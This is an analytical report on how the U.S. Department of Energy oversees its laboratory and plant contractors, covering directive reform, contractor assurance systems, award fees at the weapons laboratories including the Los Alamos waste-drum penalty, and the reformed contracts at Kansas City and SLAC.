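On August 13, 2026, the department announced its latest attempt to cut its rules. According to *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), officials reviewed "a targeted set of directives" on day-to-day operations with laboratory leaders and specialists. The department said it was updating outdated and duplicative requirements at its laboratories, plants and sites while keeping rigorous safety and security standards. It cited more than three decades of recommendations from Congress, GAO, the National Academies and others. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the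 changes would give scientists, engineers and technicians more freedom to focus on their missions.

The announcement names no individual orders and gives no figures for what the department removed, so it is evidence of what the department intended but not of how much relief contractors received. The department could keep its promise to maintain security standards either by leaving the security directives alone or by rewriting them.

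Judging by earlier reforms, this one could cut the number of directives without reducing the work, if the department merged documents or moved instructions into an attachment. Contractors would benefit only once the changes reached their contracts and site offices stopped expecting the old procedures. In the department's favor, it involved laboratory leaders in the review, as the commissioners had recommended in 2015 for new rules.

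### Contractor assurance as a substitute for inspection

Cutting rules is easier if federal officials have another way to know that a laboratory is safe and well run. The contractor assurance system is supposed to provide this. The department introduced it in 2005 and revised the order behind it in 2007 and 2011.

Glauthier and colleagues thought the system worked best at the Office of Science laboratories. Argonne's radiation protection program had repeatedly broken federal regulations under the old style of oversight. The site office then worked with the laboratory and a more closely involved contractor, the University of Chicago, to fix the problems, and the program came into compliance. After Argonne adopted its assurance system in 2010, the site office did fewer independent reviews and more joint ones.

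Some officials at headquarters had taken Argonne's violations as proof that the assurance system was failing. People at the site replied that the system had made the violations easier to see. Both interpretations are reasonable, because finding many problems can result from good detection or poor prevention. The successful outcome supports the site's view, but closer involvement by the university and the site office could also have produced it.

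The weapons laboratories saw much less benefit. In May 2015, GAO found that NNSA had not fully established how its field offices should use information from these systems, so each office followed its own procedures. NNSA had also stopped a headquarters process for validating the field offices' approaches to oversight, and may not have had enough qualified staff. According to Glauthier and colleagues, federal staff examined every system a laboratory set up but did not reduce their other oversight, so the systems added another layer of inspection. NNSA was already preparing to replace its policy.

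This seems to have had more to do with what NNSA's field-office staff did than with how many of them there were. NNSA had between 81 and 86 field-office employees at each weapons laboratory, while the Office of Science had between three and 40 at each of its sites, but the weapons laboratories are much larger. Relative to the laboratories' budgets in fiscal 2014, NNSA had about 39 field-office staff per billion dollars and the Office of Science about 36. These figures exclude the support centers, where NNSA had many more people.

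Federal staff at Y-12 had deferred to the contractor's system, which may also have made NNSA reluctant to rely on contractors' reports. By 2015, its staff had the opposite problem of checking contractors' systems without relying on them.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026), published on August 26, two weeks after the department announced its revised directives. It covers the Office of Environmental Management's cleanup of radioactive and hazardous waste, not the management of research. GAO examined three cleanup contracts, at Hanford (Washington State), Idaho and Los Alamos, but did not choose them as a representative sample. The cleanup contractor at Los Alamos, N3B, is separate from the contractor that runs the laboratory.

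The field offices at Hanford and Idaho had rated their contractors' systems as generally effective, but neither had defined "effective" or set criteria for it. Their own records contained reasons for doubt:

- At Hanford, the contractor reviewed 33 issues from its two most serious categories and found that it had improperly closed and poorly documented 13 of them.
- At Idaho, 15 radiological events in eight months, such as workers not wearing radiation badges, put people at risk of overexposure. An Idaho official pointed out that the system had exposed the trend, but also that it took 15 events to do so.
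- At Los Alamos, the field office did not decide whether the system was effective. In 2023, N3B found that staff at three nuclear facilities were not properly qualified for various tasks, and the resulting stop-work order delayed waste disposal and cleanup by 90 days.

N3B's own review that year found that employees were reluctant to enter problems in the tracking system and that managers pressed them to rate problems as minor. Yet the department's fee evaluation for the same year listed better participation in the assurance system as one of the company's strengths. GAO found no evidence that a poorly performing assurance system had reduced the subjective fee at Idaho or Los Alamos from fiscal 2022 through 2024. Contracting officers at all three sites did not recall any rating being lowered for that reason.

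Cleanup work produces visible physical incidents, so these cases may be weak evidence of how well an assurance system would monitor research. But some of the weaknesses extend beyond cleanup. The order that requires assurance systems applies across the department and does not define an effective one. The department's independent assessment office studied about 4,000 safety issues at nine sites, only three of them cleanup sites, and reported in 2024 that contractors had managed a quarter of the issues inadequately. Four contractors had labeled hundreds of violations and deficiencies as optional improvements or suggestions, so they acted on them late or not at all.

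Contractors and federal staff also differ in how much they trust the systems. In a March 2026 survey by an association of the department's contractors, 62 percent of the 37 contractor employees who answered called their systems effective, while 67 percent of the 24 federal employees called them only "somewhat effective." The percentages are rough because so few people answered, but the gap is consistent with the records GAO examined.

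The department accepted all four of GAO's recommendations. It agreed to define effectiveness, decide how headquarters would use the information, assess the field offices' oversight, and set clear expectations and consequences in contracts. But in response to a 2022 report by the nuclear safety board, the department had also agreed that it should develop better criteria. In January 2026, officials at the cleanup office's headquarters knew of no concrete action to develop them.

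The reports could become less reliable if the department attaches consequences to the wrong measure. Officials told GAO that contractors have an interest in presenting favorable figures and may leave out unfavorable ones. Penalizing contractors for hiding or misclassifying problems would avoid this, but the department would need federal staff who can find problems independently.

The cleanup office has been losing those staff, with its federal workforce falling from 1,272 to 856 between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2025, according to Nuclear News' *GAO* (2026). Officials expect to rely more on assurance systems because they are short of people. Yet headquarters has not carried out its scheduled assessments of field-office oversight since 2020. It also did not know about the 15 radiological events at Idaho, although the field office said it had reported them.

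## Performance fees at the weapons laboratories

The cleanup contractors earned much the same fee whether or not their assurance systems worked. For the weapons laboratories, Glauthier and colleagues wanted the department to abolish yearly award fees, while POGO wanted NNSA to cut fees more when contractors failed. Both could be partly right, since a yearly fee might distort routine work and still be useful as a penalty to withhold after a serious accident.

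### One year's fee, step by step

The fee year is the federal fiscal year, from October 1 to September 30. GAO's *Performance Evaluations Could Better Assess Management and Operating Contractor Costs* (2019) describes how NNSA evaluated its contractors from fiscal 2013 through 2016:

1. **The plan.** At the start of the year, NNSA set out what it expected. By fiscal 2016 its contractors shared six goals: the weapons mission, reducing nuclear threats, work for other sponsors, science and engineering, operations and infrastructure, and leadership. Each goal carried a share of the award fee. At Los Alamos, the weapons mission carried 30 percent and operations 35 percent.
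2. **The measures.** Under each goal were several broad objectives, such as maintaining a healthy research environment. NNSA added a few "key outcomes" for each contractor, which were usually specific tasks that officials could mark as done or not done.
3. **The evidence.** During the year, program offices and the field office reported on the contractor's work. They could also draw on inspections and the contractor's self-assessments. The contractor received interim feedback.
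4. **The rating.** Field office managers, program managers and NNSA's leaders met to compare all the contractors and rate each one on each goal. "Excellent" was worth 91 to 100 percent of the fee for that goal, "Very Good" 76 to 90, "Good" 51 to 75, "Satisfactory" 50 or less, and "Unsatisfactory" nothing.
5. **The payment.** A senior official chose the exact percentage within each band, and NNSA added up the amounts. For fiscal 2015, NNSA sent its fee letters in December and released the evaluations the following May, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor's *NNSA Releases Site Performance Evaluation Reports* (2016).

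For fiscal 2016, NNSA awarded the Los Alamos contractor 92 percent of the fee for the weapons mission and 74 percent for operations. Given each category's weight in the total, the weapons rating cost the contractor 2.4 percent of its total award fee and the operations rating 9.1 percent. A manager who wanted to earn more the next year had a clear reason to work on operations.

NNSA had no written procedure for collecting the evidence or turning it into a rating. GAO found that the official who determined the fees had changed two fiscal 2012 awards by hand. One change gave the Los Alamos contractor an extra year on its contract, although its rating was too low to earn one. The other raised the Livermore contractor's fee enough for it to earn an extra year too. The evaluation reports did not explain either change. NNSA later cited a waiver that credited the Los Alamos contractor with accepting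 responsibility for its problems, and said its new process would prevent such changes.

### From the university to for-profit companies

The University of California had run Livermore since it opened in 1952, and it also ran Los Alamos. After the failures described earlier, the government put both contracts out to competition, and the university kept a role by joining with industry. A new company, Los Alamos National Security, took over Los Alamos in June 2006. POGO's *Nuclear Contractor's Award Fee Slashed by 90 Percent* describes it as a for-profit partnership between the university and Bechtel, an engineering and construction firm. A similar company took over Livermore in October 2007.

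The new contracts offered much larger fees than the university had received. A university may want to run a laboratory for the prestige and access to good scientists, but an engineering company also expects a profit.

Performance pay at Livermore predated the new company. The university earned 92 percent of its available performance fee in both fiscal 2006 and fiscal 2007. In fiscal 2008, its first year, the new company could earn up to $31.9 million in performance fee on top of a fixed fee of $21.9 million.

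The laboratory's new contractor received only half of its performance fee. In April 2008, department inspectors ran a mock attack on the laboratory and found serious weaknesses in its guard force and in how it protected classified material. NNSA also deducted almost $1.5 million because key managers had left before completing their two-year commitments. The contractor was responsible for those departures, but it had probably inherited some of the security weaknesses, since the inspection came only about six months after the handover.

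### How much money was at stake

Glauthier and colleagues compared each weapons laboratory's available fee with its budget from the department. The table's last column adds GAO's figures for the share of the performance fee that contractors earned in a typical year.

| Laboratory | Available fee | Share of budget | Median share of performance fee earned, 2006–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | $63.4 million | 3.17% | 81% |
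| Livermore | $45.9 million | 3.83% | 86% |
| Sandia | $28.1 million | 1.56% | 86% |

Fees averaged 1.76 percent across the laboratories, so the commissioners' complaint about high fees applied to Los Alamos and Livermore. Lockheed Martin's subsidiary also ran Sandia for profit, but at about half the Los Alamos rate, so a company will evidently run a weapons laboratory for less than 3 percent. The higher rates at the other two laboratories probably owe less to the profit motive than to the government's wish to attract bidders when it opened those contracts to competition.

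The Los Alamos figure includes fixed fee, although the commissioners called all these sums award fees. It matches the total of $63,406,380 that GAO reports for fiscal 2014, of which only about $40 million depended on the yearly ratings. The Sandia figure seems to include fixed fee too, because POGO put the performance part at $9.8 million, about a third of the $28.1 million.

Combining the fixed fee with the award fee makes ratings look more generous than they were. POGO complained that Sandia's contractor had received 93 percent of its award fee just after the Inspector General reported on the contractor's illegal lobbying for a contract extension. According to GAO, the contractor received 81 percent of its award fee for fiscal 2014. Including the fixed fee raises the figure to about 93 percent, so POGO was probably quoting the combined figure.

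### The waste drum and the 90 percent cut

On February 14, 2014, a drum of radioactive waste that Los Alamos had packed improperly burst at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository in New Mexico. The plant is the country's only disposal site for this type of waste, and it did not reopen for disposal until 2017.

The accident happened in fiscal 2014, the year in which $63.4 million in fee was available, so the numbers are comparable. NNSA reduced the payment in two stages.

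The first was the ordinary evaluation, in which NNSA gave the contractor 87 percent of the fee available for weapons work, 30 percent each for science and leadership, and nothing for operations. Overall, the contractor earned 45 percent of the performance fee, or $18.2 million. With about $23.4 million in fixed fee, it would still have received about $41.6 million.

NNSA then used the contract clause that allows it to reduce a fee after a serious failure. It took back all $18.2 million of the performance fee and about $17.1 million of the fixed fee. The contractor kept $6.25 million in fixed fee for work the laboratory had done for other federal agencies, which NNSA officials told GAO they could not revoke.

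The contractor therefore received $57.2 million less than the maximum, a cut of 90 percent. In a normal year, with its median rating of 81 percent, it would have received about $56 million, so the accident cost it roughly $50 million.

Based on the Commission's figures, the laboratory's budget was about $2 billion, so the $57.2 million was equal to 2.9 percent of it. However, the government kept paying for the laboratory's work, so the loss came out of the owners' profit for the year, taking most of it, rather than out of the scientists' research budget.

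A fee cut can punish a contractor, but it is a poor way to recover the government's losses because the fee can be small compared with the damage. GAO reports that recovery at the repository was expected to cost taxpayers more than $600 million. The repository's own contractor also lost fee, partly because of an unrelated truck fire, but the two companies' combined losses were only about 10 percent of the recovery cost.

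### The larger penalty

The Los Alamos contractor lost more when NNSA decided not to extend its contract. An "award term" provision had let the contractor earn extra years through good ratings. NNSA officials said the accident played a significant part in their decision to give up seven possible extra years and open the contract to competition. According to NNSA, those years were worth about $17 billion in work and up to $500 million in fee, almost nine times the fee the contractor lost in 2014.

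Several department and contractor officials told GAO that an extra year on the contract may be the most valuable incentive, because it brings in much more revenue than the fee. But NNSA had found it hard to withhold the year. In fiscal 2012, the Los Alamos contractor earned 68 percent when it needed 80 percent to qualify, and NNSA waived the requirement. Congress then required NNSA to report any future waivers. In December 2014, NNSA took back a year it had already granted, and after failing to qualify again, the contractor lost the remaining extra years. A new contractor won the competition to run the laboratory in June 2018.

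The department also took waste cleanup out of the Los Alamos operating contract and gave it to a separate contractor. This reduced the laboratory contractor's responsibilities as well as its income, but the two companies would have to coordinate at the site.

It is hard to tell whether the fee cut changed how Los Alamos worked. The operations rating fell from 49 percent in fiscal 2013 to zero in fiscal 2014, then returned to 49 percent in 2015 and rose to 74 percent in 2016. The partial recovery in 2015 was hardly a success, because NNSA deducted another $7.7 million that year over an electrical accident and an incident with highly enriched uranium. The 2016 improvement could have come from the fee cut, the threat to the contract, or repairs and training that took time to have an effect.

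### Over 90 percent in most years

Such severe cuts were rare. GAO examined 239 yearly evaluations from fiscal 2006 through 2016, covering the department's laboratories, weapons plants and other sites. Contractors received a median of 94 percent of the available performance fee, and an average of 90 percent. They received half or less because of a major safety or security failure only three times, at Livermore in 2008 and at Los Alamos and the waste repository in 2014.

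The weapons laboratories did worse than the department as a whole. Their contractors earned the following percentages of the available performance fee:

| Fiscal year | Los Alamos | Livermore | Sandia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Fixed fee only | 92 | 87 |
| 2007 | 71 | 92 | 91 |
| 2008 | 81 | 54 | 78 |
| 2009 | 84 | 79 | 82 |
| 2010 | 81 | 86 | 86 |
| 2011 | 83 | 88 | 85 |
| 2012 | 68 | 80 | 93 |
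| 2013 | 82 | 79 | 90 |
| 2014 | 45 | 87 | 81 |
| 2015 | 74 | 89 | 85 |
| 2016 | 85 | 86 | 91 |

These figures exclude separate deductions for serious failures. After those deductions, the figure for Los Alamos was zero in 2014 and about 54 percent, rather than 74, in 2015.

By contrast, the median was 94 percent at each of the ten Office of Science laboratories. Ratings that barely vary give a contractor little reason to change its behavior, and in practice the performance fee there was close to a fixed fee. The yearly evaluation could still be worth doing for the feedback alone.

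High payments do not show whether the contractors performed well or the officials were generous, partly because good marks in one area could hide a failure in another. After the Y-12 break-in, NNSA rated the contractor's operations "Satisfactory" for two years, but higher marks for weapons work and science kept its overall rating at "Good." The contractor earned 57 percent of the performance fee in each of those years, down from 92 percent the year before.

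Sandia's contractor was penalized even more lightly for its lobbying. In fiscal 2015, it paid the Justice Department almost $4.8 million to settle the allegations, and NNSA rated its leadership "Satisfactory." NNSA could have cut the contractor's fee for misconduct by senior managers, but it made no separate deduction, and the contractor still received 98 percent of the total available, including the fixed fee.

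### Does the fee cause box-checking?

The commissioners argued that a high fee made a laboratory's managers look like ordinary contractors interested only in profit. They also claimed that the yearly process led to "excessive box checking and transactional compliance." They offered no measurement of either effect. The second claim is easier to test against the evaluations.

Some of the evidence supports it. At Los Alamos in fiscal 2016, more of the fee depended on operations than on nuclear weapons. Between fiscal 2013 and 2016, NNSA gave its contractors 28 ratings below "Very Good," and 22 of them were for administrative goals. A contractor could therefore expect to lose money over safety, security or management much more often than over poor science. That gave managers a reason to concentrate on operations, even though the ratings may only show that the laboratories were better at science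 than at operations.

The Office of Science calculates its performance fee differently. The scientific score determines the fee, and a low score for operations reduces it, but a B+ for operations earns the same fee as an A+. Officials told GAO that they wanted contractors to put any savings into science instead of improving administrative systems that were already good enough. NNSA could have set a similar limit on the reward for operations without abolishing award fees.

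The complaint also fits NNSA's older evaluations better than the ones it was using when the Commission reported. Before fiscal 2013, NNSA paid for specific, measurable tasks that differed from site to site. It then switched to broad goals and judged most of them subjectively, which should have made the evaluations less like a checklist. But the remaining key outcomes still worked partly like one, because they were usually pass-or-fail tasks.

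NNSA moved further from measurable targets in fiscal 2017, when it replaced the six goals with seven "leadership" factors for a new Sandia contract and an extension of the Los Alamos one. According to GAO, the MITRE Corporation objected in a 2018 study that the new factors had no measurable standards and would make evaluation highly subjective. If NNSA pays for general excellence, contractors will have trouble predicting or disputing the result, but paying for specific tasks will lead them to concentrate on those tasks.

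Abolishing the award fee would remove only one cause of box-checking. The orders, audits and budget controls described earlier also encourage it, and they would still apply to a contractor with a fixed fee. The award fee probably made box-checking worse at Los Alamos and Livermore, where the most money depended on the fee.

### The proposal for a fixed fee

In Recommendation 6, the Commission asked the department to replace award fees at all the laboratories with "a fixed fee set at competitive rates" that took account of the contractor's risk and necessary investment. It also asked for a wider range of rewards and penalties. Glauthier and colleagues thought greater freedom to operate could be the most effective of these, and accepted that incentive fees might suit some production work. The 2013 public-administration review and the Augustine-Mies panel had already objected to performance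 fees.

A letter on the report, published by the Department of Energy (2016), supported the change on the grounds that the incentive fee created complex bureaucracy and gave the government "limited operational performance leverage" in return. In its formal reply to Congress, however, the department said that the point applied mainly to NNSA.

The department was largely right about the size of the fees. NNSA's contracts accounted for 55 percent of the department's spending on operating contracts from fiscal 2006 through 2016 but 68 percent of the fees, so NNSA paid about 1.7 times as much fee per dollar as the rest of the department. The department's reply was less convincing on bureaucracy, because the Office of Science also graded its laboratories every year, with officials and customers entering scores in an online system that calculated the fee. The Commission admired those evaluations,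 and under Recommendation 6 the office could have kept grading its laboratories while paying the same fee whatever the grades.

The government can cut a fixed fee after a failure, at least when the failure is an accident or a security breach, although the usual objection to fixed fees is that it would have nothing to cut. The clause that NNSA used in the waste-drum case also applies to fixed fees, and almost half of the $35.3 million it took back in the second stage was fixed fee.

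The clause also covers minor incidents. The contractor at the government's oil reserve lost $50,000 after a dog died of heat stress and $10,000 over an accident with a scissor lift. These deductions suggest that some box-checking would continue under a fixed fee, since contractors would still have to worry about such incidents.

A fixed fee would remove other penalties, and the clause would not help much against a contractor that was merely slow, expensive or badly managed. A lower fixed fee would also leave less to take back. At Sandia's rate of 1.56 percent, the total fee at Los Alamos in 2014 would have been about $31 million, less than the $35.3 million that NNSA actually deducted.

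POGO welcomed the fee cut at Los Alamos as a first step and called for harsher penalties against other contractors, but a year later it supported the Commission's call to end incentive award fees. These positions are compatible if the government relies on other penalties, such as reopening the contract to competition, which POGO had also urged at Los Alamos.

### Experience with fixed fees

The commissioners cited the example of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which had switched from an incentive fee to a fixed fee in about 2009. Staff there said the change had reduced the bureaucracy of the yearly award process. The laboratory's main incentive was now the prospect of more NASA research funding if it did well and less if it did badly.

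This evidence is encouraging but limited. It comes from people at the laboratory, whose director sat on the Commission, and doesn't show whether NASA got better work. The funding incentive would also be weaker at a weapons laboratory. NASA can give a planetary mission to another center, but NNSA can't easily move responsibility for an existing warhead from Los Alamos to a competitor. Cutting the laboratory's budget instead might damage work NNSA needed.

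Within NNSA itself, one company ran the Bettis and Knolls laboratories, which develop reactors for warships and submarines, under an operating contract with a fixed fee and no award fee. The fee was about 1 percent of spending, a smaller share than at any of the three weapons laboratories. Naval Reactors, the part of NNSA that the Augustine-Mies panel had praised, oversaw the contract.

This shows that NNSA could attract a contractor for sensitive nuclear work without an award fee. It is much weaker evidence that a fixed fee leads to looser control. Although the laboratories were not subject to the yearly report card, Naval Reactors reviewed their technical work every year, and its work authorizations specified the funding, the activities and the time allowed.

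Sandia's December 2016 contract was a more cautious change. Most of the previous contractor's fee was fixed, so NNSA had less to gain from abolishing the performance part. As described above, NNSA changed the measures and continued to evaluate the contractor each year. Around this time, it also moved away from award term in its new contracts. These generally combined five guaranteed years with options to extend for one or two years at a time, so contractors still had to satisfy NNSA frequently to keep the work.

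### The 2022 panel and the present terms

Six years later, an internal NNSA panel concluded that the agency should stop paying annual award fees. Defense Daily's *Ditch Award Fees For Prime Contractors* describes the panel's six members as NNSA employees. According to *NNSA report calls for reform of management and ops contracts* (Leone, 2022), the panel drew on about 250 interviews with current and former senior leaders from NNSA and its contractors, and made 18 recommendations.

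The panel thought the fee gave the people running a site incentives that conflicted with national security. A laboratory's leaders and the company's board both wanted a good score, which depended on milestones that NNSA had written for a single year. Work that was not in the milestones, or that would produce results only later, could suffer. The panel also doubted that parent companies brought enough benefit to justify the arrangement.

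It proposed five-year contracts with five-year extensions for good performance, and wanted NNSA to run its sites as FFRDCs as far as possible. A contractor would face one decision about its future every five years instead of a yearly grade. That would leave more room for long-term work, but NNSA would have to wait longer to replace a poorly performing contractor unless it terminated the contract early.

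These findings are harder to dismiss as self-serving than complaints from the laboratories, because the authors worked for the agency that paid the fees. But they interviewed senior leaders, who are closest to the fee negotiations, so the interviews may not show how much the fee affected ordinary researchers.

The panel conceded that award fees had attracted more bidders. Competition was already limited. GAO had found that about half of the department's spending on operating contracts in fiscal 2015 went to contracts it had awarded without competition or after receiving only one offer. If lower fixed fees drove away the remaining bidders, NNSA would find it harder to threaten a poor contractor with replacement, the strongest penalty it had used at Los Alamos.

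Jill Hruby, then NNSA's administrator, told Leone in October 2022 that she had read the report but had not decided which recommendations to adopt. It is unclear what she or her successors decided about the fee, or whether the contracts at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia still include a yearly award fee in 2026. A fixed fee needs special approval, so NNSA would have to justify abandoning award fees at a laboratory but not keeping them.

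## Contracts that returned authority to the contractor at Kansas City and SLAC

Changing the fee leaves the department's orders and approvals in place. At two sites, federal officials and the contractor reviewed the orders and replaced many of them with ordinary business standards or the parent organization's own procedures. The earlier was NNSA's Kansas City plant in Missouri, which makes electronic and other non-nuclear parts for nuclear weapons. The later was SLAC, the accelerator laboratory that Stanford University runs in California. Both contractors kept a performance fee, so a contractor can evidently regain authority without the fixed fee that the 2015 Commission wanted.

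### New rules at Kansas City

The department had planned looser oversight several years before Kansas City tried it. According to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2014), a senior official proposed in April 2002 that the Office of Science laboratories rely mainly on ordinary laws and national standards, with outside experts certifying their management systems. NNSA announced a similar plan that December. By April 2006, NNSA's administrator thought progress was too slow and told the Kansas City plant to go ahead.

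Honeywell ran the plant through a subsidiary, and its predecessor companies had made weapon parts there since 1949. The reforms took effect in 2007 and covered rules, oversight and fees:

- **Rules.** The field office and the contractor dropped some of the department's directives and replaced others with industry standards or standards written for the site. By 2009, the contractor counted 71 operating requirements, down from 160.
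- **Oversight.** For lower-risk activities such as business operations, federal staff stopped checking compliance and monitored the contractor's assurance system instead. This left them more time for high-risk activities such as safety and security.
- **Fees.** The award fee now depended on five outcomes: schedule, product specifications, cost, management of assets and staff, and contract standards. The contractor could earn most of the fee for adequate work. Previously, it had to exceed expectations to earn more than 60 percent.

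The plant replaced the department's quality assurance order with ISO 9001, an international standard that private manufacturers use. It also closed its fire department and relied on the city's. The contractor still had to obey all applicable federal laws and regulations.

A joint board of federal and contractor staff kept the list from growing again. Between 2007 and 2014, it reviewed 370 new or revised directives and rejected 235, usually because they did not apply to a non-nuclear site or because the plant's own standards already covered the subject. Many of those directives would have changed little at Kansas City, so the board prevented less work than the rejection rate suggests. But the board could refuse a rule outright, so the contractor did not have to negotiate over it.

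The field office also gained the power to decide which findings from outside audits the contractor had to act on. An official there told GAO that the office had never rejected a finding.

Honeywell's corporate management systems replaced systems the department had required, and the company reviewed its subsidiary's work. A 2009 study for NNSA concluded that this encouraged Honeywell to oversee the plant more actively. However, a parent's review of its own subsidiary is not independent, and after Y-12 nobody could assume that a contractor would report its own failures.

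### The claimed $14 million

The plant reported savings of almost $14 million for fiscal 2007, about 3 percent of its $434 million budget. A consulting firm, J.W. Bibler & Associates, calculated the figure in January 2008 by adding up cost reductions that it attributed directly or indirectly to the reforms. The federal field office saved $936,000 of this by not replacing eight full-time employees who left. That was only about 7 percent of the total, so most of the savings presumably came from the contractor's operations.

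The indirect savings are hard to verify. NNSA was modernizing the plant in the same period and planned to buy more parts from outside suppliers, which could have reduced costs without any change in oversight.

GAO discussed the estimate with the consultant and reported it without endorsing it. NNSA's reply, however, described an "independent audit" that had verified the savings. GAO attributes the study to the plant's contractor in one place and to the field office in another, and both had an interest in a favorable result. By 2014, nobody had updated the figure.

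The department's safety and security inspectors reviewed the reforms in March 2008. They thought the approach could provide enough oversight at lower cost, but found that the field office had missed a significant share of its planned security reviews because it was short of staff in fiscal 2007, the year it gave up the eight jobs. Some of the savings may therefore have come from reducing the oversight of high-risk activities that the reforms were supposed to protect.

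### Why the model stayed in Kansas City

NNSA tried to extend the reforms to other sites. In February 2010, its administrator told Sandia and the Nevada test site to adopt them for non-nuclear activities. That year NNSA also wrote two simplified security policies, one on classified documents and electronic media and the other on physical protection. It put them into its operating contracts in place of the department's directives. Under a 2011 policy, federal staff at all NNSA sites were to rely more on contractors' assurance systems for lower-risk work.

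After the Y-12 break-in of July 2012, NNSA put some of these efforts on hold and reversed others. It began to withdraw its simplified security policies and restore the department's directives. But the 2011 policy had named security as a higher-risk activity that deserved more federal attention, so the Y-12 officials who left the contractor to deal with broken cameras were not following the Kansas City model as NNSA had written it.

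Kansas City may also have lost some flexibility. Starting in fiscal 2013, NNSA judged all its contractors against common goals, and a field office official warned that this could make it harder to tie the contractor's fee to the plant's own objectives.

In 2014, GAO compared the conditions at NNSA's eight sites:

| Site | Owners of the contractor | Nuclear facilities | High-explosives work |
|---|---|---|---|
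| Kansas City | 1 | 0 | No |
| Sandia | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| Nevada | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| Livermore | 6 | 8 | Yes |
| Savannah River (tritium) | 3 | 9 | No |
| Los Alamos | 4 | 13 | Yes |
| Pantex | 4 | 18 | Yes |
| Y-12 | 4 | 33 | No |

Ownership matters because a single parent company can extend its existing management systems to the site, while several partners would first have to agree on whose systems to use. Reaching that agreement was an obstacle at most of the sites, but not at Sandia.

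The difference in hazards matters less than it appears from the table. Some work, such as purchasing, is no more dangerous at Sandia than in Kansas City, and NNSA could have applied the model to particular activities instead of whole sites, as it told Sandia to do in 2010.

In 2020, the National Academies reported that the Kansas City approach appeared successful after more than a decade but that NNSA had not adopted it elsewhere, and did not explain why. GAO's earlier report mentions that some elements had spread, so the National Academies presumably meant the model as a whole.

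The break-in explains why the expansion stopped in 2012 better than it explains why it did not resume for another eight years. Officials still knew about the model, since Congress ordered NNSA in December 2013 to study whether other sites could use it. But in February 2014 a senior NNSA official told GAO that the agency first had to settle the responsibilities of headquarters and the field offices. Relations with the laboratories were also poor at the time, and a field office that distrusts its contractor has little reason to stop requiring its approval, even for harmless work.

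The weapons laboratories were still asking for similar terms in 2017. Physics Today reported that the University of California wanted approval to use international quality certifications and ordinary workplace safety standards at the laboratories it helped to run. Kimberly Budil, who oversaw those laboratories for the university, complained about a new 93-page department order on emergency management that specified how many training exercises to hold each year. Kansas City had replaced the department's emergency management requirements with other standards years earlier.

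Honeywell took over the operation of Sandia that year, which seemed to offer a second chance. The new contract did not reduce the number of departmental orders, but the incoming director, Stephen Younger, expected Honeywell's Kansas City practices to lead to less intrusive oversight. The National Academies described an unnamed company whose production methods suited the plant it ran better than the laboratory it ran, and Honeywell fits that description. If Honeywell was that company, it was the right parent for Kansas City partly because the plant's work suited its methods.

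### Reading 223 orders at SLAC

In 2015, Moniz created a working group to "propose a fundamentally new type of contractual arrangement," according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Office of Science Contract Reform Efforts at SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory* (2020). Physics Today reports that a team from Stanford, SLAC and the department then spent ten months reading 223 departmental orders line by line. The team asked whether each order applied to SLAC, whether it worked, and whether it duplicated something else.

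The figure of 223 must include more than orders in the strict sense, because the department had only 87 orders for contractors in 2015.

William Madia, Stanford's vice president for SLAC, said the old contract had three clauses on buying American goods and two conflicting clauses on fees. Officials had added provisions year after year without reviewing the whole document.

The new contract took effect in October 2016 for a three-year trial. Its main changes were these:

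| Subject | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Large subcontracts | Site office reviewed those between $5 million and $25 million | Stanford could approve them itself |
| Awards without competition | Written justification | No justification below $250,000, but still a price analysis |
| Pay | SLAC duplicated Stanford's analysis of salaries | Stanford's salary structure and yearly raises |
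| Cybersecurity | Department's procedures | Stanford's procedures |
| Accelerator operations | Department's order | Department's order |

The team kept the order on accelerators because Stanford had no equivalent of its own.

The contract also exempted SLAC from 25 of the department's acquisition regulations. The old contract had contained 61 clauses from those regulations. Some exemptions seem to have replaced a standard clause with a tailored one, since later versions of the contract still include modified clauses from August 2016 on subjects such as safety and public affairs.

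Paul Golan, the head of the site office, said federal approval of a subcontract had often taken weeks or months. His staff would instead audit Stanford's decisions afterward. SLAC no longer had to wait, but the department could discover a bad subcontract only after Stanford had signed it.

Stanford's procedures were also under some federal oversight. The university already worked with the Office of Naval Research to comply with the laws on pay, so SLAC was adopting a system that another federal agency knew. A private company without such a relationship would have less to offer in place of the department's own checks.

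### The Inspector General's audit

The DOE Office of Inspector General audited the trial between June 2019 and January 2020. It found no sign that the reforms had increased risk at SLAC or materially changed federal oversight. To check purchasing, auditors examined 18 subcontracts exempt from mandatory site office review and found no errors. These made up nearly 22 percent of the dollar value of the subcontracts SLAC awarded from fiscal 2016 through 2018. The auditors chose the sample by judgment rather than at random, so the result cannot be generalized to all of SLAC's subcontracts.

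This supports the claim that the department can stop approving many subcontracts without losing control of them. The claim that the contract was revolutionary has weaker support. According to the auditors, most of the changes were administrative, such as removing duplicate requirements and clauses that did not apply to SLAC. Outside purchasing, it is hard to identify decisions that the laboratory gained the authority to make.

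The audit covered safety, physical security, personnel and purchasing. It did not list cybersecurity, although Stanford's procedures had replaced the department's there too. It also did not measure how much time or money the contract saved, or whether the research improved. SLAC, which had helped write the contract, called the trial very successful in its self-assessment of July 2019.

### SLAC after the trial

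The Department of Energy renewed the contract before these results were available. In *Energy Department Awards New Contract to Manage and Operate SLAC National Accelerator*, it announced a term from October 2017 to September 2022 and endorsed the new provisions as a response to the 2015 Commission. A further term runs from October 2022 to September 2027.

Many of the reforms were still in place in September 2024. That month's version of SLAC's contract, *DoE Contract No. DE-AC02-76SF00515* (2024), includes a clause headed "'Revolutionary' Contract", which records that the parties negotiated the terms to suit SLAC. Another clause commits the department to rely on Stanford's personnel policies as far as practical. These reforms had outlasted Moniz and two changes of administration, despite Glauthier's fear that Moniz's successors would reverse them. It is unclear whether the $25 million limit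 has changed since the audit.

One of the contract's two ways to deal with new rules is a site compliance plan, which describes how SLAC will meet the purpose of a directive by other means and identifies any parts that do not apply. If both sides agree, the plan replaces the directive in the contract. SLAC's *DOE Order 413.3B Site Compliance Plan* (2020), written a year after the trial ended, covers the order on managing large capital projects. It relies in part on SLAC's own construction specifications and contract terms, which staff had written to follow the order's intent. SLAC could therefore choose its methods, but its obligations stayed close to the department's requirements.

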